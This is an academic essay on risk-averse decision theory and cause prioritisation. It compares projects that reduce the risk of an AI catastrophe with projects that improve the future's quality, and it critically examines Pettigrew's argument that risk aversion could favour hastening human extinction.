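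These figures depend on measuring value separately from attitudes to risk, which Moorhouse and MacAskill's gamble-based definition doesn't do. Someone who uses p² gives a 10% chance of the best feasible future a weight of r(0.1), or 0.01. If they judge an ordinary future exactly as good as that gamble, they must think it has only 0.01 of the best future's value, rather than 0.1. Using 0.01 reduces the survival project's advantage from 15 to 1 to about 1.4 to 1.

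So the 15-to-1 ratio holds for someone who thinks an ordinary future contains a tenth as much good as a great one, but not for someone who arrived at a tenth by considering which gambles they would accept. Buchak allows moral value to be measured independently or derived from the preferences of a perfectly moral decision-maker. Deriving it from preferences requires separating values from risk attitudes, which can't be done with a single gamble.

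### How the ratio depends on the risk function

The 15-to-1 ratio is very sensitive to how convex r is, which the rule doesn't specify, and is also sensitive to how likely a great future already is. The table below shows the survival project's gain as a multiple of the quality project's, with the chance of survival kept at 80% and the sizes of the two projects unchanged.

| Chance of a great future now | r(p) = p^1.2 | r(p) = p^1.5 | r(p) = p² |
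|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.7 | 3.9 | 15 |
| 40% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 75% | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.1 |

With the mildly risk-averse function p^1.2, an even chance of the best feasible future is worth about 0.44, close to the risk-neutral 0.5. The survival project's gain is then less than twice the quality project's, even when a great future is unlikely.

Risk avoidance matters least to people who expect nearly all surviving futures to be great. For them, raising the chance of a great future isn't a bet on unusual luck, so raising it and raising the chance of survival improve almost equally likely parts of the distribution. Diminishing returns instead fix how much an ordinary future is worth relative to a great one, so the two projects' relative gains stay the same however likely a great future is. People can find out which kind of caution they have by asking whether they would care more about a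 future's quality if great futures became likely.

Powers of p also exaggerate the effect when a great future is very unlikely, because their slope falls to zero as p does. An equal mixture of risk neutrality and p², r(p) = (p + p²)/2, is convex but has a slope of at least a half. It gives a ratio of 2.4 in the original example, and the ratio cannot exceed 3 for any probabilities. Mild risk aversion therefore favours the survival project only modestly. Survival is more than ten times better only if the function is close to p².

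Real people's attitudes to risk may not be convex. Many people buy both insurance and lottery tickets, which economists often model with a function that is steep near 0 and 1 and flatter in the middle. *Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice* notes that people with such a function and diminishing returns are risk-averse except towards gambles with a small chance of an unusually large prize. A 5% chance of a great future is a gamble of this kind.

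For example, r(p) = 2p³ − 3p² + 2p treats a 5% chance as about 9% and a 95% chance as about 91%. With this function, the quality project's gain in the running example is 1.4 times the survival project's. Buchak acknowledges that this common pattern makes people risk-seeking about small chances of very good outcomes. So anyone who defends REU because it fits how people choose can't assume it will favour survival.

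### Bed nets, nuclear war and Mars

Buchak's 2023 paper compares three ways to spend money on doing good. One is a steady programme, such as malaria nets or cash for poor families, which almost certainly does a small amount of good. The second is "existential insurance", such as the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons or advocacy for pandemic precautions, which makes a massive disaster less likely. The third is an "existential lottery ticket", such as SpaceX's programme to colonise Mars, which makes some improbable and massively good event more likely.

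She gives the disaster a value of −100, the normal outcome 0 and the massively good event 100. (The −100 only marks how far the disaster falls below normal, and does not mean that it is worse than extinction.) Each programme adds 1 to expected value. Suppose, for illustration, that the disaster and the massively good event each have a 5% chance. With r(p) = p², the gains are:

| Programme | What it changes | Gain in expected value | Gain in REU |
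|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | Chance of disaster falls from 5% to 4% | 1 | 1.91 |
| Steady programme | Normal outcome improves by 1.11 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Lottery ticket | Chance of the great event rises from 5% to 6% | 1 | 0.11 |

Every risk-avoidant person ranks the three in this order, and risk-seeking people reverse it. What matters is where the help arrives. Insurance puts all of its benefit into situations where things would otherwise have gone terribly. The lottery ticket puts all of its benefit into situations where things turn out unusually well, and the steady programme helps in the middle. People often describe bed nets as the cautious choice because the donor can be confident of achieving something. But a risk-avoidant person who cares about how the world goes, and not about their own record, should prefer insurance that is equally good on average. (Rethink Priorities, a research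 organisation, describes a variant of REU for the donor's own record in Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, and Buchak shows that dislike of unclear probabilities can also favour the steady programme.)

A risk-avoidant person can still prefer a sure small good to insurance, and Buchak mentions one case that requires extreme caution. In this case, the sure good adds 1 to every outcome, including the disaster, perhaps because people enjoy better health before it strikes. Insurance leaves some chance of disaster, so someone who looks only at the worst case prefers the sure good. But with the illustrative probabilities above and a function of the form p^k, the sure good ranks higher only if k is over 100.

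In a more realistic case, disaster is likely. Buchak defines existential insurance as protection against an improbable disaster. The improbability matters because the slope of p² is greater than 1 only when p is above one half, so a gain that depends on surviving counts for more than a sure gain of equal expected value only if survival is more likely than not. If the chance of survival were 20% instead of 80%, the survival project's nine percentage points would add 0.0044 to REU, while a sure benefit with the same expected value would add 0.009. Making an unlikely survival likelier is more like buying a lottery ticket than buying insurance. People who think AI will probably kill everyone therefore can't use this kind of risk avoidance to argue for AI safety over malaria nets, although with a convex r they should still prefer the survival project to the quality project.

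Finally, a steady programme can beat insurance by doing more good on average. In the table above, it would need to add a little over 1.9 to expected value if insurance adds 1.

### Splitting donations and background uncertainty

Risk avoidance often favours dividing money between causes. In another of Buchak's examples, a donor has $200 and two charities, and each $100 does 2 units of good if that charity's approach works and 1 if it doesn't. Suppose each approach has an independent 50% chance of working. Every way of dividing the money has an expected value of 3, but with r(p) = p², giving everything to one charity has a risk-weighted value of 2.5 and splitting it equally has one of 2.625.

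This argument assumes that the rest of the world carries no risk of its own. Buchak says that if one charity protects against a disaster that might happen anyway, a risk-avoidant donor may do better to give it everything. The world already faces a risk of extinction, so a dollar spent on survival reduces the overall risk more than a dollar spent on improving the future's quality. Such a donor therefore has no reason to split money between small projects of each kind if their expected gains are equal.

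Background uncertainty can also cancel risk avoidance. Buchak notes that, by Tarsney's result about stochastic dominance, even a risk-avoidant person should choose the option with higher expected value if the background is spread out enough and has large enough tails. The amount of good elsewhere in the universe could be such a background. A known amount makes no difference to REU comparisons, because it adds the same number to every option. But suppose the amount doesn't depend on what happens here and is equally likely to be anything from nothing to a thousand times the value of a great human future. With the risk function p², the survival project's gain is then only about 0.1% larger than the quality project's.

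So REU, like a limit on value, strongly favours survival only if one applies it mainly to humanity's own future. With REU this is because of uncertainty about what exists elsewhere, whereas with the limit it was because of how much exists there.

### What the rule does to AI's scale

Most of the 15-to-1 ratio comes from giving less weight to the quality project's gain. With p², the survival project's expected gain of 0.009 counts as 0.0152, or 1.7 times as much. The quality project's equal gain counts as 0.00099, or about a ninth as much. Compared with a sure benefit to people alive today, preventing an AI catastrophe becomes somewhat more important and making a great future more likely becomes much less important. This function can at most double the importance of preventing catastrophe relative to a sure good, because the slope of p² never exceeds 2.

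The results are quite different for scale, which measures the value of solving the whole problem. On MacAskill's numbers, perfecting the surviving futures is 36 times as valuable as removing all the risk. If every surviving future is worth exactly 0.1, p² lowers the ratio to 16, since perfecting them gains 0.576 and removing the risk gains 0.036. If instead one surviving future in ten is great and the rest are worthless, p² raises the ratio to 176, because removing the risk would only increase the chance of a great future from 8% to 10%, which a risk-avoidant person barely values.

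A person can therefore think that small projects to improve the odds of survival are 15 times better than small projects to improve the future's quality, and also that quality is the larger problem. Under p², raising the odds of a great future has increasing returns. In the running example, going from 79% to 80% adds about 14 times as much REU as going from 5% to 6%. A donor who can move the odds by one point should put survival first. But a coalition of governments and AI companies that could make a great future nearly certain if humanity survives would gain far more by doing that than by removing the remaining risk of extinction.

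## Should choices made for everyone be risk-averse?

The survival project's 15-to-1 advantage depends on the risk function p². Calculating that advantage doesn't justify using p², especially when choosing for billions of strangers. The usual argument for allowing such functions begins with a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953.

### The Allais preferences

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2024) describes four gambles in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*. Each gamble's prizes depend on which of 100 numbered lottery tickets is drawn at random.

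| Gamble | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $5 million | Nothing |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| C | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $1 million | $1 million |

People tend to prefer B to A, because B guarantees $1 million. They also tend to prefer C to D, because a 10% chance feels much like an 11% chance and C's prize is five times as large. No set of utilities is consistent with maximising expected utility in both choices. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, preferring B to A means that 11% of the utility of $1 million is more than 10% of the utility of $5 million, while preferring C to D means that it is less.

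Risk-weighted expected utility (REU) allows both. In an earlier version of the paper, Mogensen (2022) supposes that r(p) = p² and that a person's welfare is the square root of their winnings in millions of dollars, so $5 million is worth 2.24. A then scores 0.992 and B scores 1, while C scores 0.022 and D scores 0.012. The percentage point between 99% and certainty gets a weight of 0.0199, while the point between 10% and 11% gets 0.0021.

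Expected utility theory can also fit the preferences if one redescribes the outcomes, a suggestion that Mogensen traces to Howard Raiffa in 1968. Leaving with nothing after turning down a sure million involves regret, so it may be worse than just leaving with nothing. That could well explain how people choose in the lottery, but it doesn't apply to extinction, because nobody would be left to regret the choice.

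Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, defends treating attitude to risk as a separate part of rational choice. A person has to decide how far gains in the better outcomes make up for losses in the worse ones, and averaging is only one way to decide. Richard Pettigrew's *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023) gives the example of a choice between two units of utility for sure and a 50% chance of five. The gamble has an expected utility of 2.5, but its value falls to 1.25 under a risk-averse weighting that squares the probability of winning (p²). Pettigrew agrees with Buchak that a rational person may choose either option.

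### Independence and changes of mind

Tickets 1 to 89 pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D. Without that column of the table, the two choices are identical. According to the sure-thing principle, the parts that two options have in common should not affect the choice between them, so anyone who picks B should also pick D. The independence axiom applies the same idea to probabilities.

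Buchak's theory violates the principle because the weight of an outcome depends on its rank among all the others. In gamble B, the first 89 tickets matter because they help to make the million certain. The two sides disagree about whether what would happen on one ticket can affect how much another ticket matters, and it is hard to find an argument on either side that doesn't come close to assuming its conclusion.

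Giving up the principle has practical costs, though. As Buchak reports in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, the philosopher Rachael Briggs objects that people who maximise REU lose a valuable tool for simplifying their decisions. Someone who maximises expected utility can ignore whatever her choice doesn't affect. Someone who uses REU has to know how every possible outcome ranks and how likely it is, which is a lot to know about the long-run future. Buchak denies that this or any other argument shows REU maximisers to be irrational. (Pettigrew once argued that they were, but had changed his mind by 2023.)

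Risk-averse people can also be inconsistent over time. Suppose someone with square-root welfare and p² prefers B to A, and then learns that the winning ticket is not among the first 89. She must now choose between $1 million for sure and a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. Under p² the gamble is worth 1.85 and the sure million is worth 1, so she wants to switch to A. She could have foreseen this before the draw, and would have paid up to about $15,000 then to stop herself from switching.

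The best reply is that she should choose a whole plan at the start and stick to it, which decision theorists call resolute choice. She then doesn't need to pay, although she has to pass up a gamble she now rates at nearly twice the alternative. The problem is also less serious for extinction than for the lottery. If r is a power of p and no outcome is worse than extinction, the news that humanity has survived never changes the ranking of plans for what to do next, because it multiplies each plan's REU by the same factor. Reversals occur when the news rules out something better than the worst outcome, as it does in the choice between A and B.

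### Caution as the default for other people

If many attitudes to risk are rational, someone choosing for others has to decide whose attitude to use. Buchak imagines an acquaintance whose shoulder pain is equally likely to come from a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle. Ice would reduce the pain of a pulled muscle to mild but do nothing for a spasm, which would stay moderately painful. She thinks people could reasonably choose heat for themselves but should choose ice for an acquaintance whose attitude to risk they don't know.

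She generalises this into the Risk Principle. A person choosing for someone else should use that person's attitude to risk if they know it, and otherwise the most risk-avoidant attitude that is still reasonable. Not every rational attitude is reasonable. Someone who never leaves home for fear of a car accident may be coherent but still give the worst case too much weight.

The shoulder example doesn't isolate attitudes to risk very well. If intense pain is bad enough, ice also has the higher expected value, and anyone who applied heat to a pulled muscle would be causing the pain themselves. Buchak argues more generally that people who could have done better under a different choice deserve a justification, and a stronger one the worse off they are. This includes people who do fairly well, so her principle doesn't consider only the worst case.

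As Mogensen reports, Buchak applied this to future generations in a 2019 paper on climate change. Because nobody knows their attitudes to risk, she concludes that decisions which mainly affect them should be very risk-avoidant. She suggests that caring five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half is close to the limit of what is reasonable. That makes r(0.5) one sixth but leaves the rest of the curve open. If r is a power of p, the survival project in the running example gains 76 times as much as the quality project, but if r is a straight line on each side of p = 0.5, it gains five times as much. So adopting Buchak's limit does not settle whether survival deserves modest or overwhelming priority.

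### Is risk aversion out of place in altruism?

James Snowden argues in *Does risk aversion give an agent … a good reason to donate to multiple charities?* (2015) that risk aversion is unjustified when preferences are altruistic, so someone making a single donation should give it all to one charity. In a later chapter, *Should we give to more than one charity?* (2019), Snowden separates choices that affect oneself from choices that affect others, and argues that choices affecting others should maximise expected welfare.

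An altruist's risk aversion can harm the people she means to help. Suppose 1,000 people have a fatal disease. One programme would certainly save a random 100 of them. Another has a 50% chance of saving a random 210 and otherwise saves nobody. A donor who weights lives saved by the square of their probability scores the programmes at 100 and 52.5, so she funds the first. But each patient has a 10% chance of survival under the first programme and a 10.5% chance under the second, so every patient would choose the second, however risk-averse they are about their own life.

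The donor can reply that saving nobody would also destroy a community. But if losing everyone is worse than the sum of the separate deaths, that extra loss is part of how bad the outcome is, and a risk-neutral altruist would count it too. Snowden does allow some short-term caution to help donors stay motivated to give, but this reason has little to do with how bad extinction would be.

These considerations are effective against donors who impose their own caution on strangers, but less so against Buchak, whose principle is supposed to base the caution on the people at risk. Mogensen disputes whether the principle can do so for everyone at once.

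### Respect for people who may never exist

Buchak states her principle for a choice that affects one individual. To extend it to a group, one could add up everyone's welfare in each outcome and apply the risk function to the totals, or apply the risk function to each person's prospects and then add up the results. The order makes no difference for a risk-neutral chooser with a fixed population and agreed probabilities. It does make a difference under p², as the table shows for two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, who both have that risk function. The table's first two options are from Mogensen's working paper.

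| Option | Welfare if heads | Welfare if tails | Adding welfare first | Applying p² to each person first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Opposite fortunes | 11 and 0 | 0 and 11 | 11 | 5.5 |
| Shared fortunes | 11 and 11 | 0 and 0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Both people prefer the status quo to a coin flip that gives one of them 11 and the other nothing, even though the flip guarantees a higher total. Mogensen argues that respecting people's attitudes to risk requires respecting a preference they share, which means applying the risk function to each person first. A consequentialist, for whom only the value of outcomes matters, can't do this.

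The conflict arises even if value isn't measured by total welfare. In a case that Mogensen adapts from the philosopher Jacob Nebel, one option gives Afryea gamble B from the Allais lottery and Beom-seok gamble C, and the other gives them A and D. Whichever ticket is drawn, both options produce the same two prizes, and the only possible difference is who gets which. An impartial observer therefore has no reason to prefer either option, but Afryea and Beom-seok both prefer the first. Nebel's *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020) raises a similar objection to the theory of fair distribution that Buchak builds on the Risk Principle. Nebel argues that her approach recommends some choices that go against everyone's preferences and others that guarantee a worse distribution. Weithman's *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* (2025) also rejects her assumption that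 people should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone.

Aggregation fails altogether when a choice affects who will exist. To calculate someone's REU, we need their level of welfare in every outcome. People who will be born only if humanity survives have no level of welfare in the outcomes where it doesn't, so their REU is undefined, and so is any sum that includes it. Total welfare is still defined in each outcome, so we can still apply p² to the totals, but respect for people's attitudes to risk doesn't support adding up welfare before applying p².

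Mogensen considers several ways around this. One is to count only people who are certain to exist. He finds this restriction reasonable, but it makes the principle largely irrelevant to the long-run future.

Another option is to give people who don't exist a welfare of zero, as some philosophers do. Mogensen finds this incredible, and it also produces strange totals. Suppose a million people are certain to live, and each of a billion possible people is equally likely to be among them. Each then has a one-in-a-thousand chance of existing, which p² turns into a weight of one in a million. A million lives worth 1 each would count for only 1,000 in total, whereas a million lives worth −1 each would count for almost −2 million.

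A more complicated repair calculates each person's REU given each possible population, adds these up for each population, and applies the risk function to the totals. Mogensen's counterexample, which he credits to Timothy Luke Williamson, has three equally likely outcomes with different populations and total welfare of 4, 10 and 10. With the risk function p², the method gives 4 + (4/9) × 6, or 6.67. Suppose that Csaba, who existed only in the first two outcomes, also exists in the third, with a life worth 1. The last two outcomes now have the same population, so the method merges them into one event. Within that event, Afryea and Beom-seok each have an even chance of 10, and Csaba has an even chance of 1. Their individual REUs add up to 2.5 + 2.5 + 0.25 = 5.25. Adding a good life to the third outcome therefore lowers the overall score from 6.67 to 4 + (4/9) × 1.25, or 4.56.

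In reply to Mogensen, Pettigrew argues that only the choice of *risk function* has to be justifiable to the people it affects. Ethics can settle what outcomes are worth and evidence can settle how likely they are, but neither settles how to weigh risk, so that should depend on people's attitudes to it. He would average their risk functions, giving more weight to cautious people, and apply the result to total welfare. This rule works when the population varies, and Pettigrew has used it to argue that utilitarians should favour human extinction. Mogensen answers that Afryea and Beom-seok would still feel disrespected if someone overrode a preference they share about their own lives. Pettigrew's rule can therefore be applied to future generations, but respect is a weak reason to adopt it.

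### What repetition does to a risk-averse chooser

Even if someone is entitled to be cautious, caution may rarely change what they should do. In *Risk aversion and the long run*, Johanna Thoma (2019) argues that on common assumptions rational agents judge whole courses of action, and that risk-weighted expected utility (REU) theory then makes roughly the same recommendations as expected utility theory. Resolute choice protects a risk-averse person from inconsistency over time, but because it also involves judging whole courses of action, it may leave her with little risk aversion in practice.

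In *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, Hayden Wilkinson illustrates the argument with two uses for $50. Surgery would cure one person of blindness for certain, while lobbying for better sanitation has a 1% chance of preventing 101 cases. For a single donation, the p² value of surgery is 1 and that of lobbying is about 0.01. The p² value of any gamble is the average result of the worse of two independent attempts at it. Over a long series of donations, though, good and bad luck even out, so the worse of two attempts at the whole series is only slightly below average. Lobbying has the higher expected value (1.01 against 1), so with enough donations it also has the higher REU.

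Reaching that point takes about 320,000 donations with p². That is far more than most people make, but at $50 each the total is $16 million, which a large foundation could easily spend. People who maximise expected utility with diminishing returns can switch sooner. Wilkinson calculates that with a square-root utility function, lobbying becomes the better choice after 2,540 repetitions.

Wilkinson proves that this happens for any continuous risk function when one option has a strictly higher expected value. But he concludes that this doesn't refute risk aversion, partly because repetition never makes a risk-averse person indifferent between options with equal expected values, such as the survival and quality projects. Repetition can still make the preference negligible. If a planner faced the same choice for 10,000 independent Earths and applied p² to the total, the survival project's gain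 would be only about 1% larger than the quality project's, instead of 15 times as large.

### A transition that happens once

A transition to advanced AI would probably happen only once. A foundation might make thousands of grants to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, but they would all change the odds of the same event. Making many grants therefore wouldn't average out good and bad luck, the way it would if each grant paid for a separate operation.

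Thoma could reply that anyone deciding about AI also makes many other risky decisions, and that a long enough series of them should make that person nearly risk-neutral about AI too. Wilkinson shows that this is often true, but that for any given number of later decisions, some stakes are high enough for a risk-averse theory to keep recommending the safe option. He cites Harry Truman's decision whether to use nuclear weapons as an example of a high-stakes moral choice that most people never face more than once. Humanity's survival is an even larger stake. Wilkinson's proofs also assume that the same later decisions follow whichever option one takes, but extinction would prevent all of them.

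Even if the transition turns out to be a long series of decisions about separate AI systems, the long-run argument still fails if any one decision could end the series. Fifty systems that each carried an independent 1% risk of extinction would leave humanity with about a 61% chance of survival. A better objection is that we are uncertain how much good exists elsewhere in the universe. Only someone who applies the risk function to humanity's own future can avoid that objection.

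It also matters that people would share the risk. In the last row of the table of coin flips, Afryea and Beom-seok win or lose together, and both ways of adding up give 5.5. To the extent that an AI catastrophe would kill everyone alive and a success would benefit them all, the conflict that Mogensen identifies between individual prospects and total welfare disappears for people who already exist. The Risk Principle then clearly rules out gambling with their lives at merely favourable odds. It has no such clear implication for people who will exist only if humanity survives, and they account for nearly all the value in the running example.

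One could in principle find out which risks people alive today would accept. But Buchak thinks most people's willingness to take a risk doesn't justify taking it for a stranger if a sizeable minority would refuse. By the same reasoning, an AI company could not justify gambling with everyone's lives by citing a poll in which most people supported the gamble.

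## Can risk aversion count against human survival?

A risk-averse rule favours the survival project in the running example partly because nothing in that example is worse than extinction. But if humanity survives, its descendants might be miserable for a very long time. Pettigrew (2022) includes such a future in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* and finds that even a moderately risk-averse utilitarian should prefer a higher chance of extinction.

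Pettigrew presents the argument as a challenge to longtermism and doesn't recommend acting on it. Longtermism is the view that the world's most urgent priorities are to ensure that humanity has a long future and to make that future good. He expects many people to take the conclusion as proof that the utilitarian premises are false, and in the published version (2024) he remains agnostic about what to conclude.

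### Four futures and two charities

Pettigrew measures value in years of human life lived with extraordinary pleasure. He assumes that the worst suffering is as bad as the greatest pleasure is good.

| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long happy: 10 billion people at a time live wonderful lives for a billion years | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Middling: either long and mediocre or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
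| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long miserable: 10 billion people at a time suffer for a billion years, perhaps enslaved by a small oligarchy | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can keep their money or give it to one of two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund lowers the chance of extinction by 1/10⁵. The Quiet End Foundation, which seeks a peaceful and painless end to humanity, raises it by the same amount. Either way, the other three futures keep the same odds relative to one another. (Pettigrew's text calls the change "one in ten thousand", but his formula uses 1/10⁵, which is one in a hundred thousand, and only the formula's figure gives the results he reports.)

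A donation to the Fund raises expected value by about a billion years of wonderful life. If the same money were certain to save a hundred young children from a fatal illness, it would add only about 7,000 years of ordinary life. A risk-neutral utilitarian should therefore support the Fund.

The Fund also makes the long miserable future more likely, because it raises the probability of every future without early extinction by the same proportion, about ten parts in a million. But the long happy future is 100 times as probable as the miserable one and just as extreme, so the expected gain in happiness is 100 times the expected loss from misery.

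Risk-weighted expected utility (REU) changes that ratio because it gives less weight to improvements that depend on good luck. The table shows how the Fund changes REU, in millions of years, for risk functions of the form r(p) = p^k.

| k | From the long happy future | From the middling future | From the long miserable future | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (risk-neutral) | +1,010 | +1.0 | −10.1 | +1,001 |
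| 1.2 | +121 | +1.2 | −12.1 | +110 |
| 1.4 | +14.1 | +1.4 | −14.1 | +1.4 |
| 1.5 | +4.8 | +1.5 | −15.2 | −8.9 |
| 2 | +0.02 | +2.0 | −20.2 | −18.2 |

The total reaches zero when k is about 1.41. Above that, a donor should prefer supporting the Quiet End Foundation to keeping the money, and keeping the money to supporting the Fund, because the Foundation's effects are the Fund's with the signs reversed. Pettigrew states the result for k above 1.5. A k of 1.5 is not an extreme attitude, since someone with it would swap a 50% chance of 100 units of good for about 35 units for certain.

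### How much depends on very small probabilities

The reversal happens because the risk function, p raised to the power k, is almost flat near zero. With k = 1.5, it is about 316 times steeper near certainty than at a probability of 1 in 100,000. A small change in the chance of avoiding misery therefore counts about 316 times as much as an equal change in the chance of the long happy future, which outweighs the 100-fold advantage happiness had in expectation.

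Pettigrew also tests the result under other assumptions. For k of at least 1.5, it holds whatever the initial probability of extinction, including the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of one in six. It also holds for much larger and smaller donations. Counting digital minds doesn't strengthen the case for the Fund, because a long future could hold vast numbers of miserable ones as well as happy ones. Adding value for art and knowledge can, since a happy civilisation would produce more of both. With k = 1.5, the Fund becomes the better choice if such achievements multiply the long happy future's value by more than about 2.5, a threshold that rises to about 8 with k = 1.6.

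All of these checks use powers of p, though, and other risk-averse functions give a different answer. On Pettigrew's numbers, with an equal mixture of risk neutrality and p², the Fund's gain from happiness is about 33 times its loss from misery. At Buchak's five-to-one limit on reasonable caution, the gain is 20 times the loss if the function is a straight line on each side of p = 0.5, but the Foundation is the better choice if the function is a power of p. So someone can be very cautious about ordinary gambles and still support the Fund, as long as they give more than negligible weight to a 1 in 100,000 chance of the best outcome.

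### A dystopia in the running example

The running example has no such tiny chances, so it better shows what risk aversion does when bad and good futures are both fairly likely. Suppose one percentage point of the ordinary future's probability goes to a dystopia worth −d, where d measures how bad the dystopia is compared with how good the great future is. A project then moves nine percentage points away from extinction and divides them among the other three outcomes in proportion to their probabilities.

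| Outcome | Value | Probability now | With the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dystopia | −d | 1% | 1.11% |
| Extinction | 0 | 20% | 11% |
| Ordinary future | 0.1 | 74% | 82.33% |
| Great future | 1 | 5% | 5.56% |

Each surviving outcome becomes 11.25% more likely, so the project's gain in expected value is:

0.1125 × (0.74 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1 − 0.01 × d)

This is zero when d is 12.4, so even a risk-neutral person should oppose the project if the dystopia is more than 12.4 times as bad as the great future is good.

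Under r(p) = p², the good futures add 0.01537 to REU and the dystopia subtracts 0.002226 × d, so the project stops being worthwhile once d reaches 6.9. The added risk of dystopia counts about twice as much as it does in expected value. The added chance of at least an ordinary future counts about 1.7 times as much, which offsets much of that increase, but the added chance of a great future counts only about a tenth as much.

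Risk aversion thus lowers the break-even point by a little less than half. If the dystopia is exactly as bad as the great future is good (d = 1), a function of the form p^k counts against the project only when k reaches about 13.5. Someone that cautious would value a 50% chance of the best feasible future less than a ten-thousandth as much as having it for certain.

The verdict reverses much more easily in Pettigrew's model because his middling future has only a hundred-millionth of the long happy future's value. Nearly all the good in the model therefore depends on an outcome to which a cautious person gives very little weight. In the running example, an ordinary future is likely and worth a tenth of a great one, so a risk-averse person gives survival a lot of weight. The value of ordinary futures matters to this argument at least as much as the exact degree of caution.

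The answer also depends on how bad the worst futures are. A break-even point of 6.9 seems high if suffering and happiness matter equally, but views that give suffering extra moral weight, or that limit how good the future can be but not how bad, could easily exceed it.

The break-even points also assume that people rescued from extinction face the same odds of dystopia as everyone else who survives. If the original survival project instead moved all nine points of probability to the ordinary future, it would leave the risk of dystopia unchanged, and every risk-averse person should support it however large d is.

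### Whose caution should count?

The results so far apply only to donors who are risk-averse themselves. Pettigrew argues that risk-neutral donors may have to support the Quiet End Foundation too, because people who choose for others should take those others' attitudes to risk into account.

Pettigrew imagines the leader of eight climbers roped together below a dangerous stretch of mountain. If she falls, they will all be badly injured. They agree on how likely that is, how much reaching the summit matters and how bad an injury would be, but three are cautious enough to want to descend and five want to go on. She can't consult them before the weather changes. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back. When a choice might harm people, he thinks their attitudes to risk should be combined, with extra weight for the cautious ones. Unlike a strict version of Buchak's Risk Principle, his view doesn't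 let the most cautious person decide, so a government may, for example, build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable people would refuse the risk.

Most people are risk-averse, and Pettigrew expects this to remain true. A combined risk function for everyone affected might therefore be risk-averse enough to favour the Foundation.

Suppose we combine people's risk functions using Pettigrew's weighted average, and everyone affected uses p² except for a few risk-neutral people. Those few keep the average function from flattening out near zero, and on his numbers the Fund wins once they have about 1.8% of the total weight. The Fund therefore loses only if risk-averse people have nearly all the weight, and evidence that most people are risk-averse doesn't show that nearly all of them are. Another way of combining attitudes might not give a small minority so much influence.

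Mogensen also objects that the rule can overturn a preference shared by everyone affected. Pettigrew replies that risk-neutral utilitarians have the same problem. Suppose Ann is risk-neutral and Bob is risk-averse, weighting probabilities by p^1.4. One option gives Ann a coin flip between 12 and −8 and gives Bob nothing. Another gives Bob the coin flip and Ann 1 for certain. Both prefer the first option, but the second produces a total one unit higher however the coin lands. Anyone who cares only about total welfare must therefore overrule Ann and Bob, regardless of their attitude to risk.

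Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, question why other people's attitudes to risk should count. If a person's attitude is just their judgement about how to pursue their goals, a donor who wants to benefit them has little reason to adopt it, unless the donor is their elected representative or legal proxy. If the attitude reflects what is in their interest, respecting it can conflict with impartiality, as in Nebel's case of Afryea and Beom-seok.

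They also explain the climbing case differently, suggesting that the leader may have a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent. Such a duty would also explain why a surgeon may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even without knowing the patient's attitude to risk. This explanation is simpler than giving cautious people extra weight, and it offers much less support for ending humanity, since the people whom extinction would kill haven't consented either.

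### When a choice changes people's attitudes to risk

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's next objection is a version of the non-identity problem, which arises because many choices affect both who will exist and how well their lives go. Different people may have different attitudes to risk, so a choice can change the attitudes that are supposed to guide it.

In one of their cases, a woman can have a child in her turbulent twenties or a different child in her stable thirties. The first child would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, and would grow up to be risk-averse. The second would be certain to have a satisfactory life, but would grow up to love risk. Judged by the attitude to risk of whichever child she has, she should have had the other, because the first child's attitude favours the certain life and the second's favours the gamble.

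She could avoid this by judging each option by the attitudes of the people who would exist under it. But suppose a couple can settle in a suburb, where their child would grow up cautious, or in a city, where a different child would grow up bold. Either child would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, but both outcomes would be slightly better in the suburb. If she judges each option by the attitude of the child who would exist under it, the city can rank higher, even though it offers the same gamble with slightly worse results.

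Pettigrew anticipates some of this difficulty. He says that if a risky option would be wrong for each possible population on its own, it is also wrong when we don't know which population will exist. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that every possible population would be risk-averse overall, and add that differences in how risk-averse they are would raise the puzzles again.

Those differences in caution wouldn't matter to this decision if every possible population were cautious enough to reject the Happy Future Fund. But Pettigrew would have to show that they all are, and a small risk-neutral minority can be enough to keep an averaged risk function below the threshold for rejecting it.

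### Would risk-averse people accept the conclusion?

People who buy insurance and avoid gambling would probably be appalled to be told that they should support human extinction to avoid a 1 in 10 million risk of a miserable future, especially if a wonderful future were 100 times as likely. This is a problem for REU because much of its appeal comes from fitting the choices of sensible, cautious people. If they reject what it implies here, it may misdescribe their caution.

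Pettigrew answers that expected utility theory also has implications most people would reject, such as letting a million people die to make a long future very slightly more likely, if that future would be valuable enough. He adds that people who reject the Quiet End Foundation may be rejecting the utilitarian account of value, on which only pleasure and pain matter, rather than the risk-averse rule.

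The comparison with expected utility theory is partly fair, but that theory's defenders can appeal to the independence axiom as well as to intuitions about cases. The appeal to value is less convincing. The argument only requires people to think that the worst futures are about as bad as the best ones are good, not that pleasure and pain are all that matter. It is hard to believe that people who object to ending humanity do so mainly because they reject that claim.

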